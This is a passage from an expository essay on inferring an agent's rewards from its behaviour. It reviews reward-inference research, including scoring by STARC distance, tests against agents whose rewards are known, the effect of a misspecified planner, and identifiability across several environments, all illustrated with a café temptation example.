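If Ben knew what Ann wanted, he could use her purchases to find out whether she yields to temptation as he does. Suppose salad is worth 0.5 to her and cake nothing. She would buy cake if she had Ben's planner, which adds 1 to the value of cake, and salad if her planner chose whatever she liked best. If either planner picks the other food one day in twenty, she is 19 times as likely to buy cake on a given day with Ben's planner as with the other one (0.95 divided by 0.05). When Ben had to guess her reward, that likelihood ratio stayed at 1 however long he watched.

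Nobody can look up Ann's rewards, but a tester can check how well Ben infers the rewards of agents that were built, trained or paid to pursue a reward the tester chose. If Ben infers those rewards correctly, and if Ann is like those agents, he has some reason to trust his inference about hers.

### Scoring the reward as well as the predictions

The tester gives an agent a reward function without showing it to Ben. Ben watches the agent act and looks for a reward function that would make his own planner act the same way. He gives the tester this function and a prediction of what the agent will do next. The tester compares Ben's function with the agent's actual one and his prediction with the agent's next actions, then repeats the test with many other reward functions.

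Both comparisons are necessary because Ben can correctly predict every purchase of an agent that simply likes cake and still report that it wants salad.

Measuring the error in a reward function takes some care. Skalse and Abate point out that plain subtraction misleads. Rewards of 100 for cake and 0 for salad express the same preference as rewards of 1 and 0, though the numbers are far apart. Rewards of 0.01 and 0 are numerically close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, though the preferences are opposite. They use a measure called STARC instead. It strips from each reward function whatever makes no difference to the ranking of policies, rescales the rest to length 1, and halves the distance between the results:

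d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Here s(R) is the stripped and rescaled reward function. For a single choice between dishes, one subtracts the average reward from each dish's reward and divides the results by the length of the vector they form. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. An observer who reports that the agent does not care what happens gets 0.5. Ben's answer about the cake-lover gets 1.

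A more forgiving score is the amount of true reward a perfect planner collects when it acts on the inferred reward. Suppose an agent gives cake 1, soup 0.5 and salad 0, and an observer infers 1 for cake, 0.5 for salad and 0 for soup. The STARC distance between these rewards is 0.5, no better than if the observer had reported indifference. Yet a helper acting on the inference fetches cake and collects the full reward. If the cake sells out, it fetches salad, the dish the agent likes least. A tester who wants to rely on inferred rewards in new circumstances should therefore also score them in new circumstances. Skalse and Abate prove that once the discount rate or the effects of actions change, none of the standard planner models can guarantee that the inferred reward leads to the right optimal policies, even when the observer models the agent's planner correctly.

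Ben may score poorly even with the right planner, because some behaviour reveals little about rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver with one of four possible reward functions merging into traffic, and an observer that knew the driver's planner. They scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer scored 1.383, barely better than guessing, because the driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the observer scored 0.690, because a short-sighted driver that cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake, which revealed its preference.

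The tester can interpret Ben's score only by comparing it with the scores of two other observers, one who uses the agent's true planner and one who ignores the agent's behaviour. The tester should also try rival planners on the same agents, because Ben's success favours his planner only over those that do worse.

### Paying people to want something

Economists give people known rewards using a method that Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called induced value theory. Its main condition is nonsatiation, which Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, states as a rule about choice: if choosing costs nothing and two options differ only in how much money they bring, a person always takes the one that brings more.

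An experimenter can make worthless tokens valuable by promising to pay for them. Suppose the experimenter promises a buyer $3.00 for the first token she buys, $2.50 for the second and $2.00 for the third, and the market price is $2.25. She gains 75 cents on the first token and 25 cents on the second, and would lose 25 cents on the third, so she should buy two. In Smith's notation she maximises U(R(q) − pq), where q is the number of tokens, R(q) is what the experimenter pays for them, p is the price and U is her utility for money. The best q is the same for every U that increases with money, so the experimenter needs to know only that she prefers more money to less.

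Under his next condition, complexity, Smith warns that people care about other things too. They may find trading tiresome, enjoy it as a game, or mind how much others earn. Experimenters pay a small commission on each trade to offset the effort, make the rewards large relative to the difficulty of the task, and keep each person's payoffs private. Smith concedes that the net value of a choice remains uncertain, because the experimenter controls its gross value but does not observe how burdensome the person finds it to think and act.

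Smith wanted to study how markets behave, and thought experimenters could often get round this problem in practice. It is more serious for someone testing planners, because a buyer who passes up a profitable token may have miscalculated, which is a fact about her planner, or may have decided that 25 cents was not worth the trouble, which is a fact about her reward. Nonsatiation is also a premise about how people turn wants into choices, and by Theorem 1 no record of choices can prove it, though it is a modest premise. A tester can offer people a simple choice between $5 and $10, confirm that they take the $10, and then make the arithmetic harder without changing the payoffs. If the extra effort is slight, new mistakes probably come from the planner.

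Chan and colleagues used simulated agents. They considered asking people to state their reward functions, which would be simpler, but saw that this would be circular. The experimenters would have to assume which irrationalities affect people's statements, and if they assumed wrongly, they would stay mistaken about what people want.

### Building agents that want something

A programmer who writes a planning algorithm that takes a reward function as its input knows exactly which reward the agent has. Training gives less certainty, because a network that earned its reward by reaching a green door may have learned to head for anything green. The tester therefore has to check that it still pursues the door when the surroundings change. Researchers have also trained language models on known preferences to test the models' reports about themselves, and have given models hidden objectives for auditors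 to find.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used programmed agents to test whether a machine could learn an agent's planner from known rewards. The agents moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. One agent planned perfectly. Two overvalued nearby rewards; one of these failed to foresee its own temptation, while the other took a detour to avoid it. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and the other was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose better moves more often than worse ones.

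The observer's planner was a neural network. Shah and colleagues trained it to plan perfectly in one condition and to choose with Boltzmann noise in another. In a third, they trained it on 7,000 of the agent's own policies and the rewards behind them, so that it could learn how this agent planned. Then, for each of 1,000 further grids, they held the planner fixed and adjusted a guessed reward until the network reproduced the agent's policy. The method assumes that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

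The experiment also tests a self-derived prior, because one of its observers plans perfectly and expects others to do the same. Each figure below is the true reward that a perfect planner collected by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the most it could have collected.

| Agent | Observer assumes perfect planning | Observer assumes Boltzmann noise | Observer learned the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
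| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 |
| Perfect, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Underconfident, with noise | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Average of all twelve agents | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 |

The observer that assumed perfect planning did as well with overconfident agents (87.5 per cent) as with agents that really did plan perfectly (87.3 per cent). A good score therefore does not show that the assumed planner matches the real one. Shah and colleagues suspect that mistakes mattered little in this task because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals which square that is, and a helper need only go there and stay. With noisy agents the same observer usually did much worse, and in two cases it recovered almost nothing.

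Shah and colleagues also measured how well each observer predicted the agent's moves in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. For the perfect agent, the best predictor was a version that had learned planner and reward together from a random start. It predicted 72.4 per cent of the moves, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the available reward. A version that used an exact planning algorithm in place of the network predicted only 25.7 per cent of the moves, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98.1 per cent. High accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good. Even so, ranking the observers by their predictions would have put first one that inferred the agent's rewards very badly.

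The gap between 98.1 per cent with exact planning and about 87 per cent with a network disappointed Shah and colleagues. They concluded that an observer gained much less from learning an agent's biases than it lost by using a network to plan.

Will Schwarzer and colleagues avoid this loss in *Supervised Reward Inference* by leaving out the planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of agent and matched or beat the method that learns a planner from known rewards.

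They also tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. In most tests the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. Some demonstrators acted at random much of the time, some headed for the wrong point, and some only gestured towards the place where the object should go. The researchers then trained a new agent on each inferred reward and measured how much of the initial distance to the goal it closed. Over 30 trials, agents trained on rewards inferred from gestures closed 82 per cent of that distance on average, compared with 90 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrations or assume they are good made no progress.

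These results required a lot of data. With demonstrators that circled a wrong position, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 to 0.50 when the network learned from 80 tasks instead of 1,280. It fell to 0.02 when each of the 80 tasks also had only 100 labelled states. When the labelled states missed part of the environment, the network sometimes inferred rewards there that a new agent could exploit without achieving the goal.

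A network of this kind has no planner of its own to project onto others, so the agents it is applied to need not resemble it, but they must resemble the agents it learned from. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible inference as the data grow, provided, among other conditions, that behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution. One of their demonstrators moves to the mirror image of its goal, and a network trained on it learns to infer that the goal is on the opposite side. If that network were then applied to an agent that went straight to its goal, it would infer the wrong side, and the agent's movement would not reveal the error.

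An observer with plenty of known-reward examples from agents like Ann therefore doesn't need a self-derived prior. The prior might still reduce the number of examples an observer needs. A tester can measure this by comparing how many are needed with and without the prior.

### Reading one agent through another's network

Kuhn and colleagues built an observer that does start from itself. Their agents have a network that represents the world, predicts the result of each action, and assigns that result a value. They trained one agent to collect three pieces of food on a 15-by-15 grid, and another of the same design to reach the grid's lower-left edge. The reward was 1 for each piece of food and 1 for reaching the edge, and each step reduced the reward by 0.01.

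The observing system started with the food-collector's trained weights. It received observations of the edge-seeker moving around the grid with a decoy that moved at random. It was trained to predict the next state of the grid on the assumption that an agent much like the food-collector was choosing the actions. Training minimised the sum of its prediction error, a penalty for spreading probability over many actions, and further penalties for moving its weights away from the food-collector's. These last penalties express the self-derived prior numerically, because they let the system revise its estimate of what the other agent values but penalise each revision.

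Kuhn and colleagues then had the system play the edge game using the values it had learned. After 35 episodes, its average score over five runs was far better than a random walk's and close to the edge-seeker's. An observer can therefore start from its own network, keep much of it, and adjust the values enough to copy an agent with a different goal, even with a randomly moving object in view.

The experiment was an easy test of the prior because both agents had the same architecture and learning method, and both acted in small grids that the observer could see in full. Kuhn and colleagues say that they picked a structurally similar prior by hand and have not tested what happens as the two agents become less alike. They compare the system with a random walk and with the edge-seeker, but not with a copy of itself that starts from random weights. That comparison would show how much of the success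 came from the prior.

The score also measures imitation. A system could play the edge game well while being wrong about what the edge-seeker wants. If it valued every step down and to the left, for instance, it would move in much the same way as one that valued reaching the edge. The two would behave differently if the target moved to the opposite edge. Because Kuhn and colleagues chose the rewards, they could also check the inferred reward directly. Their agents learn by adjusting the value Q of each action towards the reward plus 0.98 times the best value available afterwards. Turning this rule round gives the reward that a set of learned values implies:

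r = Q(s, a) − 0.98 × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and a′ ranges over the actions available in s′. A tester could use STARC to compare these rewards with the true ones, which were 1 for reaching the edge and −0.01 for each step. This would show whether the system had learned the edge-seeker's rewards and not just its movements.

### How close the assumed planner has to be

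No two agents plan in exactly the same way, so the self-derived prior is useful only if small differences do little harm. In simulations with small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann noise when an agent had a systematic bias could be worse than making no inference. An observer often did much better than one that assumed noise if it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or if it confused two forms of short-sightedness, valuing later rewards less and ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps. If Ann yields to temptation less easily than Ben does, he may still infer what she wants more accurately by assuming she is like him than by assuming she is rational. If she has no such weakness, he might do better to infer nothing about what she wants.

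The kind of error matters as well as its size. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), an observer that is wrong about which options a person had may lose little in some cases and, in the worst cases, infer the opposite of the person's true reward. Ben could make that sort of error if he does not know that a pillar hides the salads from Ann.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result covers environments where actions vary continuously. For any assumed planner and any set of observed actions, there is a true planner that differs from the assumed one by as little as you like, makes every observed action the most likely one, and still leads the observer to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest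 possible. They construct this planner by adding a narrow spike of probability at exactly the observed actions. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and under certain rewards a tiny interval around the observed number becomes a billion times more attractive. The observer, unaware of the spike, takes the choice as evidence of some other reward. Hong and colleagues think such a planner is unlikely to occur in practice.

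Their encouraging result limits the error when planners behave more smoothly:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ for the observer's estimate of them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities given by the true policy π* differ from those given by the assumed policy π̃. The constant c depends on the planners. Halving the divergence also halves this upper limit on the squared error. The result requires, roughly, that if an action becomes less appealing as some reward rises, it does not become more appealing again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

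Hong and colleagues also tested how the observer's error about the reward depends on its error about how the agent plans, varying the second error in small steps. On grids with a distant goal, a nearer but lesser reward and patches of lava, they made simulated agents increasingly short-sighted, or increasingly prone to underestimate the risk of slipping. In the game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where the pilot was trying to land. Ten people played the game, and a network learned to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the observer's assumed planner was moved from near-perfect play towards this human policy, its error about the landing site shrank, with no sudden failures. However, the unknown reward in each of these tasks was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the observer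 had few ways to go wrong.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' proof. Hong and colleagues measure the reward error by squared distance, which can be small even when two reward functions imply opposite preferences. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they do not establish how often their smoothness condition holds. Skalse and Abate's own results, which use STARC, are much less encouraging.

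Skalse and Abate prove that for every planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational one, some pairs of reward functions that are far apart in STARC distance lead to arbitrarily close policies. Suppose Ann chooses with Boltzmann noise, with β equal to 1, and cake is worth 0.01 more to her than salad. She then buys cake 50.25 per cent of the time. If cake were worth 0.01 less than salad, she would buy it 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer whose assumed planner is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore get her preference backwards, for a STARC distance of 1. In this example Ann has little to lose from the mistake, because she hardly cares which dish she gets, but STARC doesn't account for that because it rescales every reward function.

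Errors about discounting can do more damage. Suppose an agent values a reward one step away at 0.9 of an immediate one. A loan that brings 9 now and costs 10 at the next step is worth nothing to it, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A loan a million times larger is also worth nothing, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether its reward function contains such a term. If the agent's true discount rate is 0.95, the small loan costs it 0.5 and the large one 500,000. An observer who assumes 0.9 could therefore include a term that it thinks makes no difference but that outweighs everything else for the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that, for nearly all natural planners, even the smallest error about discounting or about where actions lead removes every guarantee of a distance below 0.5, the score for reporting indifference.

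These are worst-case results, so one awkward pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the observer would do well with almost all others. Skalse and Abate note that an observer could restore some guarantees by excluding strange reward functions in advance, provided the true one is not among them. The smooth results in Lunar Lander are compatible with this, because a reward defined by one number excludes nearly all other reward functions. A tester can use both results by measuring Ben's typical error on agents with ordinary rewards, then adding agents that are nearly indifferent and agents that trade present rewards against future ones to find where he fails badly.

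### From the test agents to the agent in question

Suppose Ben passes the test and correctly judges a hundred programmed shoppers and fifty paid volunteers, including the difficult ones. He has still learned nothing about Ann unless her susceptibility to temptation is like theirs.

Experiments in which paid volunteers trade coloured tokens are a poor guide to how people handle temptation. The tokens don't tempt anybody, so people who yield to cake and people who don't may trade them in exactly the same way. The tester could instead pay Ann to choose salad while a cake stands in front of her. That would tempt her, but she might also like cake, so the tester would no longer know her total reward. The more a test engages someone's ordinary wants, the less the tester knows about their reward. With programmed shoppers, the tester can write the temptation into the planner and still know the reward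 exactly. That shows whether Ben can interpret agents who yield to temptation, but not whether Ann is one.

Economists face a similar question about whether laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. Smith uses the term "parallelism" for the claim that they do where conditions are otherwise similar, and compares it with the assumption that the same physical laws hold on Earth and in the stars. He tells critics who call an experiment unrealistic to produce field data showing that people behave differently outside, and considers the criticism speculation without such data. This reply works for markets because economists can observe prices and quantities in both places. It does not help Ben, because checking his reading of Ann in the field would require knowing what she wants, which is what he is trying to find out.

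In some everyday situations, a tester can come close to knowing what a person wants. Shah and colleagues justify using known rewards partly on the grounds that people have strong expectations about what others want. Someone running for a train that is about to leave almost certainly wants to catch it. A tester could collect such cases from Ann's own life and score Ben on them. These cases are much closer to the café than tokens are, but they rely on a shared judgement about what people want, and the cases where that judgement is safest seldom involve conflicting wants.

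Testers can also look for signs that success will not carry over, for example by holding back whole types of agent until the observer's method is settled. If Shah and colleagues had tried only the six of their twelve grid agents that had no noise, the observer that assumed perfect planning would have scored between 82.8 and 88.0 per cent on each, and a tester might have concluded that the observer's prior was safe for agents in general. But it averaged 47 per cent on the six noisy agents. Holding back some examples of each noiseless type would not have exposed the problem, because the observer did well on all of those types.

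A tester can also make the test agents less and less like the observer and measure how quickly the observer's error in inferring their rewards grows, as Hong and colleagues did with their simulated biases. For artificial empathy, the tester could begin with an edge-seeker of the same design as the food-collector, then change its discount rate, its learning method and finally its architecture, scoring the inferred reward each time. If the error rises slowly with every kind of change, a moderate difference between observer and target is less worrying. If one kind of change makes the error jump, the tester knows to look for that difference in the target.

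To use such a curve, the tester must know where Ann belongs on it. Hong and colleagues found that the same amount of bias caused a larger reward error in one grid than in others, and that the divergence between the true and assumed policies predicted this error better than the size of the bias. But they calculate that divergence using the agent's true reward, which the tester does not know for Ann. To place her on the curve, the tester therefore needs evidence about her planner that does not depend on knowing what she wants.

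## Changing the other agent's circumstances

Ben can look for evidence about Ann's planner by changing her situation and checking whether her choices shift as his would. He might change her environment, which includes the dishes on offer, what she knows about them, and what happens after she picks one. Or he might change her incentives, for instance by paying her to choose salad. A change of environment is informative if her reward function stays as it was. A change of incentives is informative if her reward function moves in a direction Ben knows. (Interventions inside a network or a brain act on the planner itself and belong with the comparison of decision processes.)

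Most research on changing the environment takes the planner as given and asks how much more an observer then learns about the reward.

### What one environment leaves open

Suppose the café serves cake at its window tables and salad at the back. Ann may buy cake because she likes cake or because she likes sitting by the window. In the first case, let cake be worth 0.9 to her and the seat nothing. In the second, let cake be worth nothing and the window seat, which she gets one step later, be worth 1. If she values a reward one step away at 0.9 of an immediate one, buying cake is worth 0.9 to her in both cases and buying salad is worth nothing, so she makes the same purchases either way.

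This is an example of reward shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward as follows:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example, and E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states the action may lead to. In the café, Φ is 1 at a window table and 0 everywhere else. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. Shaping adds the same amount, Φ(s), to the total value of every action in state s, counting all later rewards. The planner's choices depend only on the differences between these values, which stay the same.

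Kang's proof concerns a planner similar to the Boltzmann-rational one, but which also values variety in its own actions. For this planner, shaping is the only ambiguity that a single environment leaves. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how large that ambiguity is. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The three action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in all. This leaves ten numbers free, one for each state.

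The logarithm of the probability of each action is a reward function that always fits an agent's behaviour. If Ann buys cake on 95 per cent of days and salad on the rest, it gives cake −0.05 and salad −3.0. It treats how often she chooses each food as a measure of how much she wants it. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), this reward function is enough to compare the value of any two policies, as long as the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same.

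Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when their circumstances change.

### What several environments add

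If the café moves the cake from the window to the back and serves salad at the window instead, a woman who likes cake will keep buying cake, and a woman who likes the window will switch to salad. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018), who used two methods to train a simulated four-legged ant from demonstrations. One method learned a reward mixed up with how the ant's original body moved, while the other tried to separate the two. When the researchers disabled two of the legs, the ant trained by the first method failed completely, and the other developed a new way of crawling.

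*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) asks how much an experimenter can learn about a perfect chooser by designing its environments. In one maze, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or also somewhat about a square y that it can pass on the way. The experimenter then moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. This tells the experimenter that the agent values y, and something about how much it values y compared with x.

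An experimenter who can give actions any consequences needs few experiments. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining state, they then offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. If Ann is indifferent between soup and a 70 per cent chance of her favourite dish (with her least favourite otherwise), soup is worth 0.7 to her on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment can cover many states at once and halve the remaining uncertainty about each, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

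For the noisy planner, Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not enough if one shaping term in the first and another in the second produce the same altered reward. A second café that also seats cake-eaters by the window would not help Ben. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how a tester can use the transition probabilities and discount factors to check whether the environments differ in the right way before running the experiment. They also prove that no number of environments determines the whole reward if some part of the environment, such as the weather, changes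 regardless of what the agent does. Ann may enjoy every lunch more on sunny days, but that has no effect on what she buys. For the same reason, not knowing this part of her reward does little harm as long as nobody can control the weather.

Another consequence of Cao and colleagues' theorem matters more for testing the self-derived prior. When two environments differ enough, either no reward function fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant. With 10 states and 3 actions, the two policies contain 40 independent numbers and a reward function only 30, so most pairs of policies fit no reward function. In a single environment, Ben could attribute this planner to anyone who gave every action some chance. With two environments, he may find that no reward function fits both of Ann's policies. If her wants were the same in both, that refutes the claim that she has this planner. Ben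 needs good data to conclude this. Cao and colleagues point out that when the environments barely differ enough, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the result.

### Why the planner remains open

Suppose Ben's planner and a single reward function fit Ann's choices in twenty cafés. His claim has then passed a demanding test, and so has its negated version, in which her reward function and planner both have the opposite sign. The negated version predicts the same choices in these cafés and in any others Ben could build.

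More environments cannot remove this rival, because a policy already covers every state the agent could be in, including a rearranged café. When Ben puts Ann in that café, he sees a part of her policy he had not seen, but even her whole policy is compatible with every reward function. The theorems about several environments avoid this conclusion only by fixing the planner in advance. If that planner is wrong, the method may still return a definite reward function, which might not be the agent's own. Amin and Singh also have to exclude the agent that wants nothing, because every policy is equally good for such an agent, so it could behave in any way in any environment.

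Ben can therefore use new environments to find out which of a limited set of planners Ann has, but he has to justify limiting the set in some other way.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Ben's prediction of what Ann will do in a changed café also depends on what she believes about it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much beliefs can matter even when the observer knows the agent's reward and planner. They assume that an AI system always takes the action it expects to bring the most utility, and that the observer can see that utility. They also assume "grounding", meaning that the system is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer does not know how the system thinks those effects come about.

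In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and the differences between them are hidden. The AI must then treat people who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. The table compares two models, M and N, that the AI might have learned. Each pair of answers shows whether the patient does well on treatment 0 and on treatment 1.

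| Patient type | Z without the second drug | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model M | With the drug, model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share doing well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

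Without the drug, the AI prescribes treatment 1 under either model, and the models agree on every probability an observer could measure. With the drug, an AI that has learned M still prescribes treatment 1, but one that has learned N prescribes treatment 0. The models must agree about types 1 and 4, whose Z is 1 even without the drug, but they can differ about types 2, 3 and 5 because nobody has seen those patients with Z at 1.

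Bellot and colleagues calculate how far such models can differ. With the drug, types 1 and 4 add 0.4 to the success rate of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. Treatment 1's advantage is smallest if the other three types all do well on treatment 0 and none of them does well on treatment 1. It is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, as in model N. In the opposite case, the advantage of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other one had a positive advantage in every model that fits the data, and here neither treatment does.

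Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the two bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90 per cent of the time when that outcome is good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, both bounds fall to −1 and its past behaviour gives no information about what it will do. Watching an AI that is grounded in several environments narrows the range.

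These bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, so an observer who knows more about the causes can often narrow them. But they show how Ben could misread Ann if she does something unexpected after he rearranges the café. She may have a different planner, or she may have his planner and expect different consequences. He should therefore prefer changes whose consequences she has already experienced or that he can explain to her in full. In some cases he could also measure her beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that professional tennis players want to win their service games and used this to infer how the players believed serve direction affected their chances.

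### Asking Ann to order a day ahead

Ben's planner adds 1 to the value of a tempting dish. Suppose a dish tempts him only when he could have it straight away. If the café asked him in the evening for a binding order for the next day's lunch, he would compare salad at 0.5 with cake at 0 and order salad. Someone who simply likes cake would order cake. Ben can therefore test Ann by asking the café to take such orders from her.

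The café should require her to place an order every evening, rather than make it optional. A person who doesn't foresee her own temptation, like one of Shah and colleagues' agents, sees no reason to bind herself and may not order if she has the choice, but she would still pick salad if she had to order something.

The effect on Ben's beliefs is large. After ten days of cake, he gave 70 per cent to his own account of Ann and 20 per cent to the account that she likes cake and chooses well. If each account has a one in twenty chance of being wrong about her order, his confidence in his own account rises to 98 per cent if she orders salad and falls to 11 per cent if she orders cake. The other regular, who assumed that Ann liked cake as she did, had given Ben's account only 20 per cent, but a single order for salad would raise that to 83 per cent.

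These figures assume that the accounts on Ben's original list are the only candidates. Once Ann has ordered salad, a critic can add an account on which she wants cake when she chooses at the counter, wants salad when she chooses in advance, and always picks what she wants. It fits all her choices as well as Ben's account does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Ben can fairly object that the critic built this account to match the result. If the critic had said beforehand only that Ann's tastes might depend on when she chooses, the account would have allowed for either salad or cake. If each had a probability of one half, her ordering salad would be 1.9 times as probable on Ben's account as on the critic's (0.95 divided by 0.5). That is weak evidence, but ten equally successful predictions about independent new situations would give a combined ratio of about 600.

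A critic might suggest more specifically that Ann wants cake when she is hungry, but orders in the evening after a full meal. Ben could test this separately by having Ann order the next day's lunch just before she eats today's. If hunger makes her want cake, she should order cake, but if she is tempted only by cake within reach, she should order salad.

No choice of timing can rule out the negated version of Ben's account, in which Ann wants cake but her planner reverses her wants. This version predicts salad in the evening and cake at the counter, and anyone could have written it down before the test.

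### Paying Ann to choose salad

A payment can rule out that account, given one further premise. Suppose Ben offers Ann money for taking salad at the counter, and the money adds 2 to her reward for salad. On Ben's account, salad is then worth 2.5 to her and cake, with the temptation, is worth 1, so she takes salad. If her planner reverses her wants, the payment counts against salad, and she takes cake. The table gives five accounts' predictions for the advance order, this payment, and an equal payment for taking cake.

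| Account of Ann | Order a day ahead | Paid to take salad | Paid to take cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants salad, yields to temptation (Ben's) | salad | salad | cake |
| Wants cake, chooses well | cake | salad | cake |
| Wants nothing, follows a rule | cake | cake | cake |
| Wants salad, picks what she wants least | cake | cake | salad |
| Wants cake, reverses her wants, then yields to temptation | salad | cake | salad |

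All five accounts predict cake on an ordinary day, but no two make the same predictions for all three tests. The payment for salad separates planners that respond to rewards from the fixed rule. The advance order cannot do this if the rule also covers orders. The payment does not separate Ben's account from a plain liking for cake, and neither does the amount needed to make her switch, because a small payment is enough both for someone with a weak liking for cake and for someone whose temptation only just wins.

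The premise is that Ann wants more money, which is also the main condition of induced value theory. Without it, a defender of the last account can say that she hates money and that her planner reverses this too, so the account agrees with Ben's in every column. This premise is still far weaker than the claim that she has Ben's planner.

The payment must also change Ann's reward in the way Ben intends. She may take it as a sign that the salad is stale, or resent being told what to eat. She would then keep buying cake even if she responds to rewards, and Ben would mistake her for someone who follows a rule. A switch to salad is easier to interpret, although she might have switched to please him.

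Together, the two methods can measure the temptation. If Ben's account is right, Ann takes salad at the counter once the payment for it is worth more than 0.5 to her. In the evening, when she would otherwise order salad, she orders cake once the payment for cake is worth more than 0.5. The evening payment measures how much she prefers salad, and the counter payment measures how far temptation outweighs that preference, so their sum, 1, is the strength of the temptation. Ben can have someone make him the same offers. If his sum differs greatly from Ann's, they do not yield to temptation equally, unless one of them values money much more than the other does.

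### Designing the tests

Before the café takes the first order, Ben and his critics should write down what each account predicts, how often it allows Ann to slip, and which wants and beliefs it may attribute to her. Ben should include his rule that only a dish within reach tempts. If he leaves it out and Ann orders cake, he can keep his account by saying that even the thought of cake tempted her. A rival account proposed after the results are known may still be right, but it needs a new test before anyone treats its fit as a success.

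Ben should also choose tests for which the accounts predict different behaviour. Amin and Singh give a rule for this. For each available environment, the experimenter works out the least they could learn from it, whatever the agent does, and picks the environment where this minimum is highest. Amin and Singh prove that this procedure needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. In their simulations, the agent had to find rewards of 10 and 1 on a grid of 100 squares. Even the best method that used only one maze got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5. Under this rule, another ordinary lunch has no value as a test, because it would exclude none of the five accounts of Ann. Each test in the table would exclude at least two.

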